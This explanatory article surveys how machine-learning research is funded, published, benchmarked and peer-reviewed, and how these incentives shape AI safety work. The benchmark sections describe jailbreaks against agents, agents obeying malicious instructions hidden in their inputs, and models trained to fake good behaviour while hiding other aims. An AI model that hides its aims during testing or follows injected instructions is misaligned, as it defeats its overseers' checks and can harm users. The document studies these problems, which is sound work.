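# How machine-learning research is organised, and how its incentives shape AI safety research

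## How is machine-learning research carried out and published?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. It underlies nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models behind chatbots. Researchers in universities and companies publish their results mainly at a handful of yearly conferences and judge new methods largely by their scores on shared tests. Governments, foundations and technology firms pay for the work. A small part of the field works on AI safety, the effort to reduce harm from AI systems. Safety researchers mostly train in the same university departments as other machine-learning researchers, run experiments on the same kinds of chip and send papers to the same conferences, so the habits of the wider field strongly influence which safety problems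 they take up.

### The path of a paper

A typical paper starts when a doctoral student and an adviser choose a question they can answer in a few months. Suppose they want to know whether a new training method makes language models state fewer falsehoods. The student downloads an existing model, trains one copy with the new method and another with the standard method, and compares the two on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. First attempts usually fail. Once a version of the method works, the student removes its parts one at a time to find out which produced the gain, then repeats the test on other models because reviewers will ask whether the result holds there too.

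For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper had five authors and used four GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning). The median project in the survey lasted 123 days. These figures probably understate the effort. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, and where the survey answers could be compared with the published text, 46% of first authors reported using more than the paper stated, apparently in part for experiments they left out.

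Researchers then write up their work and post it as a preprint, a public version that appears before or without peer review, usually on the online archive arXiv. Others hear of it from colleagues or on social media, and some start building on it before any reviewer has finished reading it. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted 12,520 preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. A preprint can precede formal publication by months or years, so researchers who read only formally published papers learn of new work late.

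Researchers submit a paper to a conference by a fixed deadline, usually without their names on it. The organisers assign it to several reviewers, most of whom have papers of their own in the same round. The reviewers write comments and give scores, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. Authors commonly revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. Accepted papers are nearly always presented as posters. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 papers for that year's meeting and selected 87 of them for talks.

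After publication, a paper's standing depends on whether other people use it. Most papers receive very few citations. A major exception is Faster R-CNN, a method for locating objects in photographs that four researchers presented at NeurIPS in 2015. It had more than 56,700 citations by 2025, when the conference gave it an award for lasting influence.

Research groups can build on each other's results more easily when code and data are released, and this has become much more common. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among the experimental papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Conferences began to introduce reproducibility checklists in 2019, but the improvement had already begun and did not measurably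 speed up afterwards. They also estimate that the share of experimental papers that an independent team could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less certain because it relies on an earlier replication study of only 22 papers, in which six of the seven papers with code and data were reproduced, compared with five of the fifteen with data alone.

### The main conferences

In most sciences, the journal article is the definitive version of a piece of research. Machine-learning researchers instead send their best work to conferences, a custom that came from computer science and has lasted because the field moves quickly. A conference decides on papers by a known date a few months after submission, while a journal may take a year or longer, and by then a newer method may have overtaken the one in the paper.

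Journals still publish more AI papers than conferences do. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 124,000 journal articles and 62,000 conference papers on AI in 2024. But these figures cover AI in all of computer science, including much applied work, and give little indication of where influential results appear. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the standard publication databases had patchy coverage of the leading AI conferences, so they extracted authors and affiliations from the papers themselves.

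Three conferences accept work on any part of machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) covers images and video. ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and its sister conference EMNLP cover language. Two older conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, also cover parts of AI that involve little learning, such as logic and planning. NeurIPS is the largest, with about 26,400 registrations in 2025, compared with 1,354 attendees in 2010. The big conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with lighter review where researchers can present work on topics not yet established in the main programme.

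### People and institutions

The basic unit of university research is a group made up of one professor, several doctoral students and a few postdoctoral researchers. The professor raises the money and sets the broad direction. The students choose specific problems within that direction, run the experiments and write most of the text, so a paper's first author is usually a student and its last author the professor.

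Company laboratories employ research scientists and engineers, often in much larger teams. They include frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models of their time, and firms such as Microsoft and Alibaba, which have long published at conferences. Non-profit institutes are fewer. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trains models and releases them openly, while METR, in California, tests other organisations' models for dangerous abilities. Among government bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences produces a very large amount of ordinary research, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute mainly tests advanced models.

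People move between these places, mostly from universities to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of scientific norms in AI, cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new doctorate holders go straight into industry. Students also intern at companies over the summer, and some professors hold posts at both a university and a company.

Even so, joint papers are relatively uncommon. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers (about 9%) at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023 had both academic and company authors. Maganur and Kejriwal found that joint preprints were far rarer in every large subfield than they would be if authors teamed up at random, allowing for team size. Random pairing is a demanding standard, though, since people in any profession work mostly with colleagues at their own workplace.

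### Papers, models and computing power

Universities write most of the papers, but companies build most of the leading models and own most of the hardware. The table combines publication counts with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

| Measure | Universities | Companies | Joint and other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% | 12.4% government, 4.6% non-profit | Stanford HAI |
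| AI preprints on arXiv, 2025 | about 64% | about 9% | about 28% joint | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| Notable new models, 2025 | 1 of 95 | 87 of 95 | 5 joint, 2 other | Stanford HAI |
| AI computing capacity, 2025 | under 20%, together with governments | 80% | | Epoch AI |

The percentages in the preprint row are partly estimates. Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the affiliations on 16,462 of the 44,832 preprints from 2025. They checked 50 of these by hand, and the percentages are based on the assumption that the rest divide in the same way as those 50. The academic lead is too large for an error in that assumption to overturn it, but the split between company papers and joint papers is approximate.

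Industry's share of publications grew for years and then fell. In language processing, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that fewer than a quarter of papers had a company author from 2002 to 2018, and that the share then rose sharply, particularly at EMNLP. At the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined, the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Stanford HAI found that companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six of those of 2024. These declines are weak evidence that companies are retreating from research, because *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that companies have been moving from conference papers to their own technical reports, which these counts largely miss.

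The figure for models is lopsided partly because it counts only notable models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. A university paper that explains how an existing model works, or shows where it fails, is not counted. Still, training a leading model now takes industrial resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, and that none of the notable models of 2024 came from a university.

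Hardware explains much of this. In 2019 the private sector had only 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and government laboratories ran some of the largest machines. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of private clusters has since grown 2.7-fold a year, and that of public clusters 1.8-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the difference to billions in AI investment, which allowed companies to build larger machines for training and many more to serve their users. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power.

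Frontier AI companies have far more computing power than universities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both estimates have wide margins of error. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the best available in 2024. That year Princeton University announced that it would buy 300 of them, which according to Stanford HAI placed it among the best-equipped universities in the world, and in the same week Meta announced a purchase of 350,000. Academics with access to GPUs typically had between one and eight. Public programmes help researchers who have little computing power of their own. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, for example, grants time on shared machines and has served more than 2,000 institutions. It approves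 small first projects quickly and reviews large requests competitively.

It is less clear how much the shortage holds academics back. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers, more of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by computing power, and academics reported using about as much hardware as people in industry. Hao and colleagues similarly found that, for ordinary papers, the number of GPUs per paper differed little between universities and companies, although companies dominated the upper range of total hardware speed. Studies of published papers also have a selection effect, since they omit projects that researchers never proposed because they lacked the hardware.

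The papers' topics are consistent with this. Only 13.3% of the foundation-model papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, while 48.7% dealt with using a finished model and 36.1% with adapting one. The most-used model was Llama, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) Meta had made available for download. A university group can therefore adapt, test or examine the internals of an open model fairly cheaply. If a safety problem appears only in the largest models, or only during their training, the group has to rely on a company for access or study a smaller model instead.

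### Experiment, theory and the replacement of methods

Most machine-learning research tests ideas by experiment. Coakley and colleagues classed 94% of the 2024 papers at the five conferences they studied as experimental. The share of theoretical papers fell from 15% in 2015 to 6% in 2024, but the conferences grew so fast that the number of theoretical papers did not fall.

Machine-learning research relies heavily on experiments, partly because theory gives limited guidance about large neural networks, the layered webs of simple calculations behind modern machine learning. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about small or simplified networks, but researchers can seldom use these results to predict which changes will improve a real one. Residual connections, for example, which let information skip some of a network's layers, became standard because networks trained better with them, and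 explanations followed later. Engineers likewise built and improved steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Experiments in machine learning are also cheap by scientific standards, and a researcher can often run one overnight and have a score in the morning that anyone in the field can compare with their own. But a trick that helps one generation of models may do nothing for the next.

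Sometimes a new approach makes a whole body of earlier work obsolete. Computer vision is the standard example. In the 1980s many researchers treated vision as a branch of applied mathematics, built on geometry and optimisation, and for years afterwards they designed by hand the features, such as edges and corners, that a program should look for. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet had learned its own features from the data, and its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in vision had switched to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and few people now use the older techniques. Language processing changed in much the same way after 2018, when Google's BERT showed that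 one model, trained on a large amount of ordinary text, could be adapted to tasks that had each needed a purpose-built system.

This account overstates how clean the break was. The winning method in 2012 was a revival of neural networks, which were already decades old. In object detection, deep learning replaced the earlier methods, but accuracy kept improving at roughly the same pace as before. Even so, many researchers, including specialists in the statistical models that had previously dominated machine learning, found that their expertise had lost most of its value.

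The episode gives people planning safety research a reason to ask what will remain useful after the current kind of model is replaced. A safety technique designed in 2009 for that year's learning methods would probably have been useless by 2015. The ImageNet dataset, also from 2009, was still in use after all the methods first tested on it had been replaced. Trained people also stay useful if they are willing to learn new tools.

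Leading models have also become much more expensive to train since then. AlexNet's makers trained it on two GPUs of the kind sold for video games. Stanford HAI estimates that training it produced 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide, and that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, produced about 72,816 tons. A small university group could still have the idea that replaces today's methods, but would find it much harder to show that the idea works at full scale.

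### Safety research and general capabilities

Safety research has several main, overlapping areas. Robustness research tries to keep a model behaving as intended when conditions change. Its best-known branch, adversarial robustness, deals with people who choose inputs to make a model fail. Researchers in monitoring build ways to detect problems while a system is running. For example, a second model can read the first one's outputs and flag dangerous ones for a person to check.

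Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers or users intend. Their work includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and some of their tools can also be used to monitor models. Evaluation researchers measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

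Much of this work changes the model itself, and a change made for safety may have other effects. General capabilities are what a model can do across ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, prediction, planning and following instructions. Improving them usually makes a model better at many things at once, including harmful ones. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. For example, if the student's method for reducing falsehoods also made the model better at mathematics, that improvement would be a capabilities externality.

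## How do benchmarks decide which problems get worked on?

Researchers tend to choose problems that already have a dataset and a metric, or scoring rule, because otherwise they must first spend months working on measurement. A student who wants language models to state fewer falsehoods, for example, can run the experiment only because somebody has already collected the questions and decided how to score the answers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of benchmarks to government funders, who introduced them after AI funding slumped in the 1980s to judge the results of the research they funded.

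### How ImageNet built a research area

ImageNet is the best-known benchmark that organised a whole research area. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built it by paying online workers to label millions of photographs. From 2010, its yearly contest reduced "recognising objects", which could then mean many things, to the single task of naming the main object in a photograph, out of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

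The ImageNet contest also made methods comparable. Two groups that test their programs on different photographs cannot easily tell whose program is better. ImageNet entrants trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, and the organisers scored the programs on other photographs whose labels they kept hidden. AlexNet's victory in 2012 convinced so many people who had spent years on other approaches partly because they could not attribute its margin to an easier test.

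Small gains also became visible. Most papers report ImageNet results on a set of 50,000 photographs, so an improvement of one percentage point means 500 more correct answers, far more than chance would normally produce. Researchers could keep a change that helped slightly and then add another. The winning error rate in the annual ImageNet competition fell from 28% in 2010 to under 4% in 2015.

This was an attractive area for a doctoral student because the data was free and a project ended with a number that any reviewer understood. Koch and colleagues describe benchmark scores as a kind of scientific capital that researchers collect and others use to rank them. Companies could also see which technique was ahead. Within six months of the 2012 contest, Google had bought the small firm that AlexNet's three creators founded.

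ImageNet results mattered more because the winning networks were useful for more than naming objects in photographs. A network that can tell 1,000 categories apart has learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any task involving images. Researchers adapted networks trained on ImageNet to locate objects or trace their outlines, and the networks with better ImageNet scores generally did better on those tasks too. Some of the techniques also helped outside images. Residual connections came out of work on image classification and later helped with text and speech, probably because different kinds of natural data have similar statistical structure. Progress on few other benchmarks has transferred so well, and it would have been hard to predict in 2009 that progress on ImageNet would.

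### The case for defining a metric first

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, argue that the first step in opening a new area of machine learning is to define a good metric. The field is very good at improving a number once it has one. On this view, the hard part is turning a vague worry into something a program can score. Doing so forces researchers to reduce the problem to a few components, and it lets people with no particular interest in the original worry contribute.

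Researchers are suspicious of metrics that depend heavily on human judges. Judges cost far more than an automatic test, and university researchers often need approval from an ethics board before using them. Human judgments also take longer to collect, so a team can try fewer ideas. And judges disagree with each other, which makes small gains hard to detect.

These are good reasons to want an automatic score, but they do not show that it will measure the right thing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiple-choice tests failed to reflect the open-ended ways people use chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, became popular largely because it filled that gap.

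A common compromise is to have a second language model do the grading. This is cheap, but Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) list some known faults of these graders in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Their verdicts are inconsistent about 40% of the time when the position of the answers changes, and they inflate the scores of long answers by around 15%. The survey rates scoring guides that people write for each task as the highest-quality method, but not a scalable one. Only one of the 40 benchmarks in the survey relies mainly on such guides.

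### Concentration on a few datasets

Once a dataset has become standard, reviewers expect to see results on it, and a researcher who uses a better-suited but unfamiliar one has to defend the choice. Koch and colleagues measured how far this had gone between 2015 and 2020 by examining 26,691 papers in 133 areas, such as face recognition and machine translation. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use.

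Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each area, a measure better known from studies of income inequality. It is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if every dataset is equally popular and 1 if all the papers use the same one. Suppose an area has three datasets, which papers have used seven times, twice and once. The differences are 5, 6 and 1, with an average of 4, and the average use is 3.33, so the coefficient is 4 divided by 6.67, or 0.60. The median across areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 over the period, though by less in language research.

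Other studies also found that research concentrates on a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the rest combined. It relies on the same catalogue, so it is only partly independent evidence. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car.

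Many of these datasets were also made for a different task. In half of the areas Koch and colleagues studied, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data borrowed from another task. Only about 7% of image-generation papers used a dataset designed for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use, so the few groups that could afford to build a large dataset had a lot of influence over what everyone else studied. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets. The creators of one of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew it in a dispute over privacy.

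Some concentration is necessary, as Koch and colleagues accept. ImageNet would have achieved little if every group had gone on using its own photographs. It is unclear whether the trend has continued, because the study's data ends in 2020, before chatbots became widely used, and developers of large language models now usually report scores on many benchmarks at once.

### Gaming a leaderboard

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented recent case. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports. The bigger the gap between two models' scores, the more likely the higher-scoring model is to win a vote. The method assumes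 that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 private versions on the site, while Google had ten and academic laboratories had none.

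Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the highest tends to be a lucky one. To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company free to hide the lower score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These live tests are better evidence than the paper's simulations of testing many versions, which give conflicting figures (about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, about 50 points for twenty in another).

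Companies can also train on the questions that visitors ask. By the paper's estimates, Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received under a third between them. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

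Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had a reason to find fault with it. They disclose this, and anyone with access could easily repeat the test that used identical models.

### Safety problems with and without an accepted score

Getting models to refuse harmful requests is a safety problem with widely accepted scores. A researcher sends a model a fixed list of requests and counts how many it carries out. AgentHarm, for instance, tests agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. It has 110 basic tasks covering fraud, cybercrime and other harms, and gives the agent imitation tools to do them with. Li, Fung and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks when simply asked, and 73% when the testers added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training.

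Those numbers are enough to start a line of papers. One student can look for a defence that lowers the 73% without making the model useless for ordinary work. Another can then look for a jailbreak that defeats the new defence. Both results are easy to compare with earlier ones.

Progress on detecting hidden aims is much harder to score. A model might behave well whenever it is being tested while pursuing some other goal, so its good answers would not show whether it had a hidden aim. Researchers also have no collection of models known to have developed such aims in ordinary training, which leaves them little to test a proposed detector on.

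Researchers can make artificial examples of deceptive models. *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes a benchmark called Poser that consists of 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair is consistently well behaved, and Poser's creators trained the other to fake good behaviour. A detector has to tell them apart using only their internal workings. The score measures how well the detector finds aims that researchers planted, but an aim that arose by itself might leave quite different traces.

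The survey by Li, Fung and colleagues suggests that tests of a model's own tendencies are fairly rare. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they found from 2023 to early 2026, six test for tendencies such as scheming or resisting shutdown, while 26 test how an agent copes with pressure from users, its surroundings or other agents. Only four concern harmful requests from users, but the survey excluded benchmarks for ordinary chatbots, so this count is weak evidence of how much attention that problem gets overall.

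Researchers probably neglect hidden aims partly because there is no good benchmark for them. But the neglect could also explain the missing benchmark, since a confusing or unfamiliar problem attracts few people, and few people will then build benchmarks for it. We can't separate the two effects using these counts.

An accepted score does not settle which model is safer. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement between them. W was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. The benchmarks test different risks, so all four rankings could be correct. But a developer that wants to look safe has some freedom to choose a benchmark on which its model ranks well.

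### What safety benchmarks measure, and who uses them

The largest review of the subject is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They read the papers behind 210 safety benchmarks and classified each benchmark by the risks it covers, how it scores them and how it connects the score to real-world harm. They did the coding manually and describe their counts as indicative rather than exact.

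| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only known risks, with triggers fixed in advance | 170 |
| Rely mainly or only on pass–fail rates | 166 |
| Use single questions and answers, without longer conversations | 143 |
| Base definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| State which risks they cover and leave out | 72 |
| Distinguish degrees of severity | 36 |

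Fixed lists, single questions and pass–fail answers are the most common benchmark features, and also the easiest to build and run. Yu and colleagues found only seven benchmarks that looked beyond known risks and new variations on them. We would expect this pattern if research drifts towards whatever is easy to score, although we cannot tell from a count of benchmarks what their makers would otherwise have built.

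A pass–fail rate can be adequate for comparing two defences on the same requests, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a model will do in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's rate of failing to refuse each kind of request by how often that kind appears in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, and requests for sexual content are over a hundred times as common. By this formula, about 1 conversation in 100,000 would involve a failure over self-harm, against about 900 in 100,000 for sexual content. (The paper gives 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The formula still ignores severity, and a single failure over self-harm could easily matter more than many failures over sexual content.

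For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, mostly on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. The developers hoped their benchmarks would help measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone had adopted them. One had posted a benchmark on a popular public site and presented it at a conference, but still "didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

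Those who worked in industry used internal safety evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and they changed constantly. By contrast, only one of the five developers regularly updated a published benchmark. That developer gave each dataset an expiry date, assuming that new models would soon have been trained on its questions. The others lacked the time, the money or a good reason to update theirs. Developers have little reason to maintain a benchmark that nobody seems to use, and an outdated benchmark is less likely to attract users.

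A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the interviewers' own contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is. It does fit Yu and colleagues' finding that 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data. If the pattern is general, a safety benchmark may strongly influence which papers academics write while barely affecting how companies test their products.

### Prizes for new benchmarks

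Building a good dataset is slow work, and Koch and colleagues note that the field values it less than inventing a new method. NeurIPS has tried to correct this with a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and others have tried to do so by offering money.

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced a competition with prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for safety benchmark ideas. Entrants needed to submit only a short description, not a finished dataset. The money was to come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Oliver Z, who wrote on the Center's behalf, later confirmed that the competition had lost its funding.

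A second attempt, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It drew nearly 100 submissions. In April 2025 the Center gave three of them $50,000 each and five others $20,000 each. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to score. The competition therefore favoured problems that were easy to measure, even though it was meant to widen the field. Poser was the only winner focused directly on hidden aims.

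Half of the winners mainly measure what a model is able to do. They cover hacking (two of them), understanding biology protocols and a model's knowledge of its own situation. Such tests can warn of danger, but they do not work like ImageNet. A higher score means a more capable and possibly more dangerous model, so a safety researcher would not want the field to compete to raise it. (Many scores presented as measures of safety also rise with general capabilities, which is a different problem.)

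The prizes probably didn't cause much of this work. AgentDojo, a first-prize winner that tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, came out before the award, and its co-developer Invariant Labs had presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. Cybench, another first-prize winner, consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using it when the Center announced the results. The money may have encouraged other entrants or drawn attention to good work, but there is no way to tell how many of the submissions would have existed without it.

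Cybench did not stay useful for long. In April 2026, a year after the prize, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. According to the newsletter *Agentic AI*, the company called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

The same has happened to other hacking tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a founder of Armadin, a security-testing company, saying that the company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells an alternative to such tests, so it has an interest in calling them useless, but Cybench's history supports the general point. In June 2026 Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a harder benchmark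 with tasks such as breaking into a restricted network.

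## What do peer review and academic careers reward?

A paper reaches a leading conference only if a few reviewers approve it, however well its method scores on a benchmark, and reviewers have more to read every year. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of just over four each. Submissions to NeurIPS's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference needed 20,518 reviewers, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*.

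ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, which it reports as an acceptance rate of 27.4%. It accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision. The organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. (These three groups add up to 59 more than the stated total.) The 27.4% rate is the better guide to a new paper's chances, because authors often withdraw after seeing poor reviews.

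NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of submissions. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers for 2026, 49% more than the year before, compared with 6,352 at ICML. The first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90 papers. The number of accepted papers does not show whether NeurIPS accepted a larger share of submissions in 2026 or received more of them.

### How consistent are the decisions?

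In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, tested their review process by splitting the reviewers into two committees and having both judge the same 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions. Neither committee knew which of its papers the other was also judging.

The best-known result is that each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other had accepted. Price (2014) calculated this figure in *The NIPS Experiment*, a blog post written within days of the announcement. Price knew that each committee was supposed to accept 22.5% of the 166 submissions, which is 37 or 38 papers, and that the committees had disagreed on 43. If those disagreements were split evenly, each committee rejected 21 or 22 of the other's choices, or about 57%.

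Price compared this with pure chance. If the second committee had picked 22.5% of the papers at random, any paper the first committee accepted would have had a 77.5% chance of rejection by the second. On these figures, the real committees were closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

The 57% was too high. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, published the full counts, which showed that the committees had accepted 43 and 44 papers, more than the target. Each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The figure expected by chance also falls, to about 74%. Because so few papers were accepted, the estimate is imprecise, and the share of accepted papers that a second review would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

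Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale at NeurIPS 2021, which they chaired (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
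| Share of one committee's choices that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if decisions were random | 74% | 77% |

The 2021 results show no sign that decisions had become more random since the first experiment, although submissions had grown more than fivefold and many researchers believed this had added noise. But submissions have more than doubled again since 2021, and the 2025 chairs think growth does add noise, because they had to recruit less experienced reviewers and more first-time area chairs (the senior researchers who recommend a decision on each paper).

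The two committees agreed far more about weak papers than about strong ones. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Accepting about a third of submissions instead of a quarter would not have made decisions more arbitrary, relative to chance.

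Much of the disagreement between reviewers is honest difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: the quality all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounts for half of the variation that remains once generosity is removed. In a simulation with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on roughly 62% of accepted papers. That is higher than the observed 50%, but within the margin of error. Adding reviewers improved the agreement, though by less each time.

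Authors are no better than reviewers at ranking papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed roughly a third of the time. Authors also put their papers' chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the real rate.

### Can reviewers recognise important work?

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the NeurIPS 2014 review scores with the papers' citations. They found no correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05) and a weak correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. At ICLR 2020, scores were only very weakly related to later citations after controlling for the accept or reject decision.

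This is partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, since a useful tool may be cited far more often than a deeper result. Still, the most-cited rejected paper of 2014 has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own judgment, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes a paper easier to build on.

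Reviewers seem better at spotting poor papers than at picking the best ones, and this is a large part of the case for keeping peer review. Researchers run extra experiments and check their proofs because they expect a reviewer to ask, so review improves papers before anyone reads them. Anonymous reviewers also tell beginners things that colleagues are too polite to mention. If conferences abolished review, readers would probably rely more on social media and famous names, making it harder for unknown students to get noticed.

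Cortes and Lawrence also defend some of the inconsistency. Two committees that simply accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. It is better for reviewers to make different mistakes, because a shared prejudice would shut out the same kind of paper everywhere. This variation helps a student with an unusual safety idea, since the next committee may accept a paper that the last one rejected. About a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at another conference or in a journal.

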